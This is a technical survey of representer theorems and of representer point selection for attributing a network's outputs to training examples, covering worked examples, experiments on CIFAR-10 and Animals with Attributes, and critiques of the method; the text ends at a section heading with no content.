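Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2009), in *When is there a representer theorem?*, settled the question for differentiable penalties. In their setting the model is a vector $w$ in a space with an inner product, its output on example $i$ is $\langle w, x_i \rangle$, and its penalty is $\Omega(w)$. (In an RKHS, $w$ is the function $f$, and $k(x_i, \cdot)$ takes the place of $x_i$.) They assume that solutions exist and that the space has at least two dimensions. Then some solution is a weighted sum of the $x_i$, whatever the training data, exactly when

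$$\Omega(w) = h(\|w\|) \quad \text{with } h \text{ non-decreasing}.$$

If $h$ is strictly increasing, every solution has this form.

The proof first removes the loss from the problem. Given any solution of the regularised problem, consider the vector with the smallest penalty among all those with the same outputs on the training points. Its loss is the same and its penalty is no larger, so it is also a solution. The proof therefore only needs to consider smallest-penalty vectors for fixed training outputs. This step works for any loss. The converse, that the sum form must hold for fixed outputs if it holds for the regularised problem, requires a mild condition on the loss. Squared loss meets this condition, as do the hinge and logistic losses with at least two examples, but a constant loss does not.

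What remains is a geometric condition on the penalty:

$$\Omega(w + p) \geq \Omega(w) \quad \text{whenever } \langle w, p \rangle = 0.$$

For a penalty to give a sum over training points, adding to any vector $w$ a vector orthogonal to it must never lower the penalty. If this holds, we can drop the part of a solution that is orthogonal to the training points, as in the classical proof. To see that the condition is also necessary, suppose $w$ is the only training point and its target is $\langle w, w \rangle$. The vectors that meet this target are exactly those of the form $w + p$ with $p$ orthogonal to $w$, and the only multiple of $w$ among them is $w$. So if some solution is a multiple of the training point, it must be $w$, and no $w + p$ can have a smaller penalty.

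A differentiable penalty that meets the condition has zero slope at $w$ in every direction $p$ orthogonal to $w$, because adding $p$ or $-p$ to $w$ cannot lower the penalty. Movement along a sphere centered at the origin is always orthogonal to the current position, so the penalty is constant on each sphere and depends only on the length of $w$.

Dinuzzo and Schölkopf (2012), in *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces*, replaced differentiability with lower semicontinuity, which lets the penalty jump as long as it takes the lower value at the jump. This allows hard constraints, such as a penalty of zero for vectors of length up to 1 and infinity for longer ones. Because the penalty may not have a derivative, they turn a vector in many short steps, each orthogonal to the current vector. Each step lengthens the vector slightly and cannot lower the penalty. Turning a vector by 90 degrees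 lengthens it by 13% in ten equal steps, but by only 1.2% in a hundred. With enough steps, they can turn any vector to the direction of a longer one without exceeding the longer one's length. A similar argument shows that the penalty never falls along a straight line away from the origin, so the longer vector's penalty is at least as large as the shorter one's.

*Characterizing the Representer Theorem* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) then removed the continuity requirement. A penalty gives a sum over training points exactly when it is never smaller for a longer vector than for a shorter one. Vectors of equal length can still have different penalties. For example, a penalty can be zero on the unit ball except at one point of its surface, where it is 1, and infinite outside the ball. Such differences can occur at no more than countably many lengths. They cannot occur if the penalty is a norm,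 so the only norms that qualify are multiples of the Hilbert norm.

All these results require the form to hold for every training set. With a particular training set it may hold under any penalty, because if the training points span the whole space, every vector is a weighted sum of them. This is normal in the last layer of a network. With 512 features and 50,000 training examples, the feature vectors will usually span all 512 dimensions, and even randomly chosen parameters are then a weighted sum of them. In that case we can't learn anything about training from the fact that the weights exist. The useful part of the theory is the formula $\alpha_i = -L_i'/(2n\lambda)$, which depends on the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$.

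### An ℓ1 penalty in two dimensions

The ℓ1 norm $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Used as a penalty, it tends to set many parameters to exactly zero, which makes it popular for models with far more features than needed.

Suppose the only training point is $a = (1, 2)$, and the model must meet its target of 5 exactly. The only multiple of $a$ that does so is $\theta = (1, 2)$, whose ℓ1 norm is 3. But $\theta = (0, 2.5)$ also meets the target, and its norm is 2.5, the smallest possible. Per unit, the second parameter raises the output twice as much as the first but adds the same amount to the norm, so the ℓ1 solution uses only the second. The difference between the two vectors, $(-1, 0.5)$, is orthogonal to $a$, so adding an orthogonal vector lowers the penalty here.

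No weight on $a$ can reproduce this model. At the test point $(2, -1)$, whose linear-kernel similarity to $a$ is zero, any multiple of $a$ gives an output of 0, while the ℓ1 solution gives $-2.5$. If some error is allowed, using squared loss and $\lambda = 1$, the solution is $(0, 2.375)$, which is not a multiple of $a$ either.

Diwale and Jones (2018), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem for Hilbert Space - Valued Functions*, extend the representer theorem to the ℓ1 norm by enlarging the set in which the solution must lie. This set includes sums of training points whose coordinates have each been rescaled separately. In the example, rescaling the coordinates of $a$ can produce any vector in the plane, so the theorem no longer narrows down the solution. In general, it guarantees only that some solution gives zero weight to every feature that is zero in all training examples, which is of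 little use for finding the examples behind an output.

### Penalties on matrices

The parameters of a classifier's last layer form a matrix. Argyriou and colleagues studied matrices for multi-task learning, where each column $w_t$ of a matrix $W$ belongs to one task and the tasks may have different training inputs. If the penalty is the sum of the squared entries, each $w_t$ is a weighted sum of the inputs for its own task, and the tasks do not affect each other. They therefore considered a looser form, in which each column may be a weighted sum of the inputs for all tasks.

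As in the vector case, adding an orthogonal part must not lower the penalty, but now every column of the added matrix must be orthogonal to every column of $W$. For differentiable penalties, and inputs with at least twice as many dimensions as there are tasks, this means that the penalty is a function of $W^\top W$ that never decreases when a matrix with no negative eigenvalues is added to $W^\top W$. More penalties qualify than in the vector case, including the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of $W$), which favours low-rank matrices and so makes the tasks share a few directions. The group lasso, which removes whole features from all tasks at once, does not qualify.

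Yu and colleagues also weakened differentiability to semicontinuity for penalties on matrices, but could not remove the continuity condition as simply. In their example, the penalty equals the rank of the matrix, except at one matrix $X$ of rank 1, where it is 1.5. The representer theorem still holds for this penalty, even though $2X$ is larger than $X$ and has a smaller penalty.

### Exact shares for ℓ1 models

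The ℓ1 example rules out a weighted sum of ordinary inner products with the training points, but not other ways of dividing the output among the training examples. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, divide it using a similarity measure that depends on the fitted model.

At the minimum of the average loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel:

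$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L_i'\, x_i + \lambda g = 0.$$

Here $g_j$ is the sign of $\theta_j$ if $\theta_j$ is not zero, and some number between $-1$ and 1 if it is. In either case $|\theta_j|\, g_j = \theta_j$. Solving for $g$ and multiplying its $j$-th entry by $|\theta_j|$ therefore recovers the parameters, and the output at a test point $x$ becomes

$$\theta^\top x = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i \sum_j |\theta_j|\, x_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{L_i'}{n\lambda}.$$

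The similarity is an inner product in which each feature counts in proportion to the size of its parameter, so features whose parameter is zero do not count. In the example with squared loss, the training weight of $a$ is 0.5. Its similarity to $(2, -1)$ is $2.375 \times 2 \times (-1) = -4.75$, so its share is $-2.375$, which is the entire output.

The similarity between a training example and the test point depends on all the training examples, because they jointly determined $\theta$. In the classical theorem, the kernel is fixed before training, so removing an example changes only the weights of the others. Here, removing an example can also change how similar the others are to the test point.

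The division is not unique either. The derivation works with any symmetric matrix $M$ that has no negative eigenvalues and satisfies $Mg = \theta$. Tsai and colleagues use the diagonal matrix of the $|\theta_j|$, but $M = \theta\theta^\top / \|\theta\|_1$ also works, since $\theta^\top g = \|\theta\|_1$. With this choice, the share of example $i$ is $\alpha_i f(x_i) f(x) / \|\theta\|_1$, where $f(x) = \theta^\top x$. These shares also add up exactly to the output, but they rank the training examples the same way for every test point with a positive output, and in reverse for every one with a negative output. The diagonal matrix is the more sensible choice because it compares inputs feature by feature, not because its shares add up exactly.

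Tsai and colleagues tested their values on ℓ1-regularised logistic regressions for three datasets. The largest, a collection of newsgroup posts, has about 20,000 examples and 1.36 million features. For each test input, they removed the 1% to 5% of training examples with the most positive values, retrained the model and recorded the average change in its score. They compared their method with the ordinary inner product (using the same training weights), an influence function restricted to the non-zero parameters, and random removal.

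| Dataset | Weighted similarity | Ordinary inner product | Influence function | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | −3.73 | −2.47 | −2.58 | 0.01 |
| Gisette (handwritten digits) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.53 | 0.01 |
| Rcv1 (news texts) | −3.21 | −2.78 | −2.65 | 0.01 |

A larger fall is better. The new values also did best when the experimenters removed the examples with the most negative values. The new values were at least 25 times as fast to compute as the influence function.

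Shares predicted the effect of removal better than influence functions did, even though influence functions estimate that effect directly. One possible reason is that the test removes hundreds of examples at once. Similar examples can make up for the loss of one example, but not for the loss of the whole group. The test therefore supports using the shares to find influential groups, but it does not establish that they predict the effect of removing a single example.

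### Recommendations

Nuclear-norm penalties are common in recommendation, where the data are an incomplete table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model fills in the table with a low-rank matrix, which gives every user and every item a short vector. The predicted rating is the inner product of the user's vector and the item's vector.

For these models, the derivation of Tsai and colleagues gives two exact ways to write a user's predicted rating of a film as a sum over training examples. One is a sum over the other users who rated the film, each weighted by their similarity to this user. The other is a sum over the other films this user rated, each weighted by its similarity to this film. The two sums have no training example in common, so they explain the same prediction in entirely different ways. Tsai and colleagues merge the two lists and rank all the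 ratings together. The merged values add up to twice the prediction, so they are no longer shares of it.

They also apply the formula to models without a nuclear-norm penalty, assuming that training regularises them implicitly. These include ordinary matrix factorisation, which fits the user and item vectors directly, and YoutubeNet, a recommender that computes the user vectors with a deep network. The exact sum does not hold for these models. At a stationary point of matrix factorisation without a penalty, the slopes of the loss with respect to a user's vector cancel, so the values of that user's ratings add up to zero whatever the prediction is.

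The rankings were still useful. On a million film ratings, rescaled to run from $-1$ to 1, removing the 10 to 50 ratings with the most positive values lowered the nuclear-norm model's prediction by 0.225 on average. The drop was 0.196 for matrix factorisation and 0.227 for YoutubeNet. Choosing the ratings with a fast approximation to influence functions instead gave drops of 0.101 and 0.096. Removing random ratings had almost no effect.

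In one example, a matrix factorisation model predicted that a user with 87 past ratings would give *Star Trek VI* 3.89 out of 5. Three other *Star Trek* films were among the six ratings with the largest values in magnitude, although the model was not given titles or genres. The top two were *Men in Black*, which the user had rated 3, and *Diabolique*, a thriller the user had rated 2, and both had negative values. Each value is a similarity multiplied by the slope of the loss, so a film whose rating the model fits badly can outrank a more similar film whose rating it fits well.

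### Composed kernels

So far the model has been linear in its features. *A representer theorem for deep kernel learning* (Bohn, Griebel and Rieger, 2017) extended the theorem to functions applied one after another, like the layers of a network. Each function comes from its own RKHS and has its own penalty, which must increase with the function's norm.

With two layers, an inner function $g$ turns the input into a vector and an outer function $f$ turns that vector into the output. Their theorem gives

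$$f(g(x)) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, k\big(g(x_i), g(x)\big),$$

and $g$ is itself a weighted sum of kernel functions at the training inputs. The proof applies the classical argument to each layer. Replacing $g$ by its projection leaves its values at the training inputs unchanged, so $f$ receives the same vectors as before, and projecting $f$ then leaves the training outputs unchanged. Both projections can only lower the penalties.

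If $g$ has $d$ outputs, the search is over $n + nd$ numbers. Finding the outer $n$ is a convex problem if the loss and penalty are convex, but finding the inner $nd$ usually is not and can have many local minima. Learning $g$ makes the model more flexible. In one illustration, a standard kernel fits a function well when it has a sharp crease along one of the axes but does badly when the crease runs diagonally. Rotating the input by 45 degrees first solves the problem, and learning $g$ can find such transformations automatically.

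This is still a sum over training examples, but as *Analysis of Structured Deep Kernel Networks* (2021) notes, the kernel in the sum is itself learned during fitting. A training example affects the output both through its own term and through $g$, which appears in every term. The outer weights divide the output exactly among the training examples, but they don't separately measure each example's effect on $g$. Explaining a network through its last layer alone has the same limitation. Later work obtains sums over training examples that cover all layers, but using other methods.

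### Sums over knots and neurons

Two other representer theorems for networks lead to sums that do not run over training examples at all. Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, lets training choose the activation function of each neuron, the curve that turns the neuron's total input into its output. The penalty on each curve is its second total variation. For a curve made of straight segments, this is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The optimal network can then have activation functions of the form

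$$b_1 + b_2 x + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \max(0,\, x - \tau_k),$$

with a bend, or knot, at each $\tau_k$. For a single curve through $n$ data points, at most $n - 2$ knots are necessary.

The smoothing spline with a penalty on the squared slope also consists of straight segments, but its knots, the points where it bends, are all at data points, and each of its terms corresponds to one data point. The knots in Unser's solutions can be anywhere. Take the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the targets 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The function $\max(0, x - 1.5)$ passes through all four points with one knot, at 1.5, between two data points. Joining the four points with straight segments requires two knots, and Unser's penalty is the same for both functions.

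The single term in $\max(0, x - 1.5)$ does not belong to any of the four data points, although all of them helped to determine it. For example, if we remove the point at 0, the best curve through the other three has its knot at 2 instead of 1.5, and its output at 1.5 changes from 0 to 0.25.

Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove a similar result for whole functions of several variables. Roughly speaking, their penalty adds up how sharply a function bends across every possible flat boundary in the input space. With a strictly convex loss and suitable data, one of the functions that minimise loss plus penalty is a network with a single hidden layer,

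$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \max(0,\, w_k^\top x - b_k) + c(x),$$

where $c$ is an unpenalised linear function plus a constant. The number of neurons $K$ is at most the number of data points minus the dimension of the unpenalised part. For one-dimensional inputs this is again $n - 2$. Nobody specified a network in advance: the search covered all functions with a finite penalty, and a finite network came out as a solution.

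The penalty does not come from an inner product, so the function space is a Banach space but not a Hilbert space. The space has no reproducing kernel, and the orthogonal projection used in the classical proof is not available. The penalty behaves like an ℓ1 norm on the neurons' strengths, which is why a few neurons are enough.

Parhi and Nowak connect this penalty to weight decay, even though weight decay is a sum of squares. Multiplying $w_k$ and $b_k$ by a positive number and dividing $v_k$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The scaling that minimizes $v_k^2 + \|w_k\|^2$ reduces it to $2|v_k|\,\|w_k\|$, which is proportional to the neuron's strength rather than to its square. Weight decay on both layers therefore acts as an ℓ1 penalty on neurons, whereas weight decay on the last layer, with the features fixed, is a squared Hilbert norm.

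A trained network's output is a sum over hidden neurons by construction. If the features are held fixed and the last layer is at a stationary point, the penalised part of the output is also a sum over training examples, and only this second sum attributes any of the output to the data.

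## 2018: a network's output as a sum over training examples

The last layer of a classifier is a linear model of the features that the earlier layers compute, so the formula for the weights of a penalised linear model applies to it. Yeh and colleagues used this observation to build a method for explaining networks. They derived the sum over training examples for a deep network, adapted it to already trained networks, and tested it mainly on photographs. The derivation is short, but it is harder to say what the weights in the sum mean, especially when the network was trained without a penalty.

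### Deriving the sum

Write $z_i = \Theta_1 \mathbf{f}_i$ for the logits of training example $i$, where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is its vector of last-layer features and $\Theta_1$ is the last layer. Let $L_i$ be the loss on that example. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \lambda \|\Theta_1\|^2,$$

with $\lambda > 0$. At a stationary point, the gradient with respect to $\Theta_1$ is zero:

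$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Theta_1} + 2\lambda\, \Theta_1 = 0.$$

Solving for the last layer gives

$$\Theta_1 = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Theta_1}.$$

The last layer affects the loss on example $i$ only through the logits $z_i$. If we raise the entry of $\Theta_1$ for class $j$ and feature $m$ by a small amount, logit $j$ rises by that amount times the $m$-th feature of the example. The chain rule therefore gives $\partial L_i / \partial \Theta_1 = (\partial L_i / \partial z_i)\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top$, and

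$$\Theta_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}.$$

Multiplying both sides by the features $\mathbf{f}_t$ of any input $x_t$ gives its logits:

$$\Theta_1 \mathbf{f}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t.$$

The training weight $\alpha_i$ is a vector with one entry per class. For class $j$, the representer value of example $i$ is $\alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t$, and the values of all $n$ examples add up to logit $j$. Yeh and colleagues call an example excitatory if its value is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. (Usage varies: Hammoudeh and Lowd call the weight alone the representer value.)

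The only assumption about training, made in the first step, is that the gradient with respect to the last layer is zero. The result therefore holds even at a poor local minimum or a saddle point, and the earlier layers need not be at a stationary point. The derivation also does not use the orthogonality argument of the classical proof.

The loss must be differentiable and the last layer must have an ℓ2 penalty. The gradient of $\lambda\|\Theta_1\|^2$ is a multiple of $\Theta_1$, so we can solve for the layer. If $\lambda = 0$, the second step would divide by zero. If the last layer also adds a bias to each logit and the penalty covers it, we can treat the bias as the parameter of an extra feature that always equals 1. This feature adds 1 to every similarity. An unpenalised bias stays outside the sum, as in the semiparametric theorem.

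*Total stability of kernel methods* (2017) had already stated the formula for the weights in kernel methods with a convex, differentiable loss, as a special case of a theorem from 2009. Yeh and colleagues applied it to features that a network has learned, at a stationary point of an objective that need not be convex, and used the terms of the sum to explain the network's outputs.

### The weights of a classifier

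With cross-entropy loss, the slope for each logit is the predicted probability $p_{ij}$ minus the label $y_{ij}$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weights are therefore

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}.$$

Suppose a network assigns a training example probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for three classes, and the first class is correct. The example's weights for those classes are then 0.33, −0.24 and −0.09, each divided by $2\lambda n$. An example's weight is always positive for the correct class and negative for the others. Its weights add up to zero, and no weight can exceed $1/(2\lambda n)$ in absolute value.

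In many networks the features are the outputs of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the inner product of two feature vectors is never negative. The sign of a representer value then depends only on the training example's label. Examples of class $j$ never lower logit $j$, and examples of other classes never raise it.

For a small example, take a network with a single logit $z$, which gives label 1 the probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. It has two training examples, with features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and labels 1 and 0. Let $\lambda$ be about 0.0672, so that $2\lambda n$ is 0.269. The stationary last layer is $\Theta_1 = (1, -1)$, as the weights confirm:

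| Features | Label | Logit | Probability of label 1 | Label minus probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | −0.269 | −1 |

Adding the feature vectors with these weights gives $(1, 0) - (0, 1) = (1, -1)$, which is the last layer again. A test input with features $(2, 1)$ has a similarity of 2 to the first example and 1 to the second. The first example contributes 2 to the logit and the second contributes −1, so the logit is $2 - 1 = 1$.

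Yeh and colleagues describe the weight as a training example's "resistance" to minimising the norm of the last layer. In the worked example, the penalty pulls both parameters towards zero, while the first training example holds one at 1 and the second holds the other at −1. If the second example keeps its weight in the objective, removing the first lets its parameter fall to zero, and the test logit drops from 1 to −1. This drop of 2 equals the first example's share only because the two feature vectors are orthogonal and do not change.

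### If training stops early

Suppose that training had stopped with the last layer at $(0.9, -0.9)$. The formula would then give weights of 1.07 and −1.07, and the sum for the test input would be 1.07. The actual logit would be 0.9. In general, if $G$ is the gradient that remains for the last layer, the logits differ from the sum by

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\, G\, \mathbf{f}_t.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the factor $1/(2\lambda)$ is 500, so even a small leftover gradient can make the sum inaccurate. Yeh and colleagues therefore ask for a stationary point "with high precision".

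Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the last layer has seldom converged to a stationary point when training ends, and they expect poor estimates unless one trains it further. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) makes the same observation about deep networks in general. The formula also requires a sum over all the training examples, but that paper's comparison applied it to a random subset.

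If the network already has a penalty on its last layer, Yeh and colleagues freeze the earlier layers and continue to fit the last one with a more precise optimiser, either L-BFGS or gradient descent with a line search. L-BFGS uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective, and a line search chooses the length of each step by checking how much the objective falls. With the features fixed, the problem is convex and small enough to solve quickly.

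### Copying a trained network

Often the network to explain had no penalty. One could add a penalty and retrain, but as Yeh and colleagues point out, training might then reach a different stationary point, and the values would explain a network that behaves differently. They instead keep the earlier layers and fit a new last layer to imitate the original one:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its features and its predicted probabilities $p^{\text{orig}}_{ij}$.
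2. Starting from the original last layer, minimise the average cross-entropy between the original probabilities and the new ones, plus $\lambda\|\Theta_1\|^2$, by gradient descent with a line search.
3. Compute the training weights at the minimum.
4. For each input to explain, compute its features, take their inner product with those of every training example, and multiply by the weights.

The penalty makes the minimum unique, so the starting point affects only how long the search takes. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the copy come closer to the original but can slow the search. DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, the documentation of a software library that implements the method, instead calls for "a strong" ℓ2 penalty, and the library's users must choose $\lambda$ themselves.

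The same approach works for a hidden layer that ends in a ReLU, if one treats its activations as the outputs to explain. Yeh and colleagues give a convex loss for this case. For one neuron with input $z$, and original input $z^{\text{orig}}$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(z, 0)\, z - \max(z^{\text{orig}}, 0)\, z.$$

If the original input is 3, the loss is lowest at $z = 3$. If the original input is negative, any $z \leq 0$ minimises the loss, because the neuron outputs zero for all of these values. Yeh and colleagues call a loss "suitable" for an activation function if minimising it always reproduces the original activations.

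Copying changes the meaning of the weights. The original probabilities now take the place of the labels, so

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p^{\text{orig}}_{ij} - p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}.$$

A training example has a large weight if the copy fails to match the original on it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, call this weight the surrogate derivative. The example's label no longer appears in the formula, so it can affect the weights only through what the original network learned.

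To see how much this matters, take a one-logit network whose original last layer is $(2, -2)$, and three training examples with features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. With $\lambda$ about 0.025, the copy's last layer is $(1, -1)$:

| Features | Original probability | Copy's probability | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.15 | −1 |
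| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The original network fits the third example worst, so the training loss has its steepest slope for that example, 0.5 in size compared with 0.12 for the other two. But the example has zero weight in the copy, because the penalty leaves its output unchanged. Someone who used the copy's weights to find the examples with the strongest pull on the original network would miss the third example.

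The values also add up to the copy's logit rather than the original's. For test features $(2, 1)$, the original logit is 2 and the copy's is 1. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 brings the copy's logit to 1.90. With several classes, the copy's logits can differ from the original's even if the copy reproduces every probability, because adding the same number to all the logits of an input does not change its softmax probabilities. If the original logits are 12, 11 and 10, the copy's may be 1, 0 and −1. The copy's logits add up to zero because each example's weights do, so the values do not include any constant that the original adds to all classes.

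Sui, Wu and Sanner objected in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021) that such an explanation may describe the modified network and not the original. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with several values of $\lambda$. The sum correlated almost perfectly with the network's predictions at every value, but the leading examples changed. For one test image, the top three training images at $\lambda = 0.00001$ were all different from the top three at $\lambda = 0.0001$. A close match between outputs is therefore not enough to make the ranking trustworthy. Users of the method should at least check whether the ranking stays the same when $\lambda$ changes.

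Recent applications still have this problem. *PARIS* (2025), a method for pruning imbalanced training sets, refits the last layer by least squares with an ℓ2 penalty and stresses that the refitted layer may differ from the trained one. It also treats removing an example as setting its contributions to zero. This is correct only if the remaining examples keep the same weights, and refitting generally changes those weights.

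### Learned features and interchangeable weights

Even for a network that is exactly at a stationary point, the sum has two limits. The first is that the features came from training on all the examples, so subtracting one example's share may not give the output of a network trained without it. In the two-example network above, the test logit is 1 and the second example's share is −1, so subtracting that share gives 2. But suppose that, without this example, the earlier layers had learned to give the test input the features $(1, 1)$ instead of $(2, 1)$, and the first example's features and weight had stayed the same. The logit would still be 1, so removing the second example would have no effect on it, even though the example's share is −1.

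The sum is still correct in this case, but it leaves out the second example's effect on the features. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that such omissions can matter in practice, because some attacks that plant harmful training examples are clearly visible in a network's last layer, while others are visible only in its first.

The second limit is the non-uniqueness already seen in kernel ridge regression: with more examples than features, many sets of weights give the same last layer. In the three-example network, $(1, 0) + (0, 1) - (1, 1)$ is zero. We can therefore add any multiple of $(1, 1, -1)$ to the weights without changing the layer, but the shares for test features $(2, 1)$ change:

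| Weights | Last layer | Shares of the test logit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | (1, −1) | 2, −1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, −2, 1 | (1, −1) | 0, −2, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 0, −1 | (1, −1) | 4, 0, −3 | 1 |

The third example has no share in the first division, the largest positive share in the second and the only negative share in the third. All three divisions are exact for every input. Tsai and colleagues prove that, in general, adding any vector that the Gram matrix sends to zero changes the weights but not the function. With 50,000 training examples and 512 features, the weights for each class can change in at least 49,488 independent directions without affecting the function.

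Only the weights in the first row satisfy the stationarity condition, because only they equal the slopes of the loss divided by $-2\lambda n$. Tsai and colleagues reasonably argue for this choice because it captures how sensitive the loss is to each prediction.

### Checking the sum on CIFAR-10

Yeh and colleagues first checked the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an already trained VGG-16, a deep image classifier. They fitted a copy of the last layer with $\lambda = 0.001$, computed the sum for every training and test image, and applied softmax to it. The resulting probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual ones, on both training and test images. The whole procedure took less than a minute.

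This confirms that the optimiser came close enough to a stationary point for the sum to work. It is a weak test of the middle of the range, because most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, and two accurate classifiers that agree on the class will correlate strongly on such data. It also doesn't show whether the weights are the right ones, because all three sets of weights in the table above would pass it equally well.

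### Finding wrong labels

The next experiment used the values to clean a dataset. Yeh and colleagues took the automobiles and horses from CIFAR-10 and flipped 40% of the labels. A logistic regression trained on the mislabeled data had a test accuracy of only 0.55. They then simulated a user who inspected the training images in a given order and corrected any wrong labels, and they retrained the model on the partly corrected data. They ordered the images by the size of each image's training weight for its own label, by influence functions, or at random. All methods used the same penalty, 0.01, and the results are averages over five random splits.

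Training weights and influence functions found about the same number of wrong labels, and both did better than chance. Retraining after the corrections gave higher test accuracy with training weights than with influence functions.

The result is useful for data cleaning, but it hardly needs the theorem. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an example's label, the weight for that label is $(1 - p)/(2\lambda n)$ and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. Both increase as $p$ falls, so ranking the examples by weight orders them the same way as ranking them by training loss. The experiment shows that a badly fitted example is more likely to have a wrong label. It does not use the similarity between examples, and its model, logistic regression, has no learned features.

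The published reviews of Yeh and colleagues' paper describe an earlier version of the test, on handwritten 1s and 7s, that did include an order by loss. In that version, the representer order multiplied each weight by the example's similarity to itself, so it could differ from the order by loss, and it restored accuracy fastest. One reviewer asked why, after the simulated user had checked 15% of the data, random inspection had led to a more accurate model than the orders by loss or influence, even though it had found fewer wrong labels. That reviewer later lowered the paper's score. Another reviewer also lowered the score, partly because they doubted that a large value indicates a wrong label, since the large positive values in the paper's pictures tended to belong to correctly labelled images.

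Sui and colleagues later repeated the test on horses and cars with a ResNet and averaged the results over ten random splits. Training weights again did clearly better than chance, so the practical result holds for a deep network too. Later work on label noise uses other models to find the wrong labels.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) raises a more general objection to tests of this kind, which is that they measure the influence of a training example on itself. Explaining a prediction requires knowing how training examples affect a different input. The paper recommends tests that remove information from the training data as well.

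### Bears, rhinos and antelopes

To explain individual predictions, Yeh and colleagues used Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to a test accuracy of over 90%, fitted a copy of its last layer, and found the training images with the largest positive and negative values.

For a picture of three grizzly bears, the top positive examples were similar pictures of grizzly bears, and the top negative ones were similar-looking animals from other classes. Influence functions gave much the same result. For a picture of a rhino, according to Yeh and colleagues, influence functions returned nothing helpful, while the negative representer examples included elephants and zebras that one might confuse with a rhino. In further examples, the positive images always had the same label as the test image and the negative ones always had a different label.

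The labels are weak evidence because the formula nearly guarantees this pattern. A penalised copy is usually less confident than the original network, so a training image gets a positive weight for the class that the original assigns to it and negative weights for the other classes. The visual resemblance is more informative because it depends on the features the network has learned.

The network misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the top inhibitory examples for the antelope class. Each shows antelopes but is labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appear beside larger animals. They suggested removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

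The network had misclassified one of the four training images as a deer, so they also predicted that most of its errors on antelopes in the training set would be to label them deer. It had misclassified 8 of the 863 training images of antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

The four images are useful because they show an ambiguity in the data that a person can fix. The claim that they caused the errors has much weaker support. An image with the label "elephant" can lower the antelope logit, but this does not explain why the deer logit was the highest. The errors in the training set would look the same if antelopes simply resemble deer. Yeh and colleagues also do not compare the 12 misclassified images with the 166 that the network classified correctly. The same four images might top the lists for those 166 too, especially as later work found nearly identical explanations for all inputs of a class.

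Retraining without the four images, or with corrected labels, would have tested the claim directly. One reviewer suggested taking a correctly classified test image, removing the 5% or 10% of training examples with the largest absolute values, retraining, and seeing when the prediction changes. Later studies ran removal tests, though not on these antelope images.

Another reviewer questioned whether such lists explain a prediction, since the person looking at an inhibitory image has to work out for themselves what is wrong with it. This reviewer wanted a heat map marking the relevant part of the training image, such as the unlabelled antelope, and thought the paper should present the method as a debugging tool. That description seems right for the antelope example, where the values narrowed the search to four images and people noticed what the images had in common.

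The paper does contain heat maps, but they mark the test image. If we differentiate both sides of the sum with respect to the pixels of the test image, we get

$$\frac{\partial (\Theta_1 \mathbf{f}_t)}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \frac{\partial (\mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The left side is a sensitivity map, which shows which pixels would affect the logits most if changed. Each term on the right is one training example's contribution to the map. For a picture of a zebra, the overall map highlighted the face. The contribution from a training image with a clear view of a zebra's face highlighted it most strongly, while those from less clear images emphasized the background more. These maps help show what the network treats as common to a training image and the test image, though the paper gives only two examples.

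Yeh and colleagues also tried the method on a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.5% accuracy. For one negative review, the top excitatory example was another negative review, and the top inhibitory example was a positive review that used many negative words to describe a character in the film. The pair is plausible, but they called the experiment preliminary.

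### Speed and vanishing influence values

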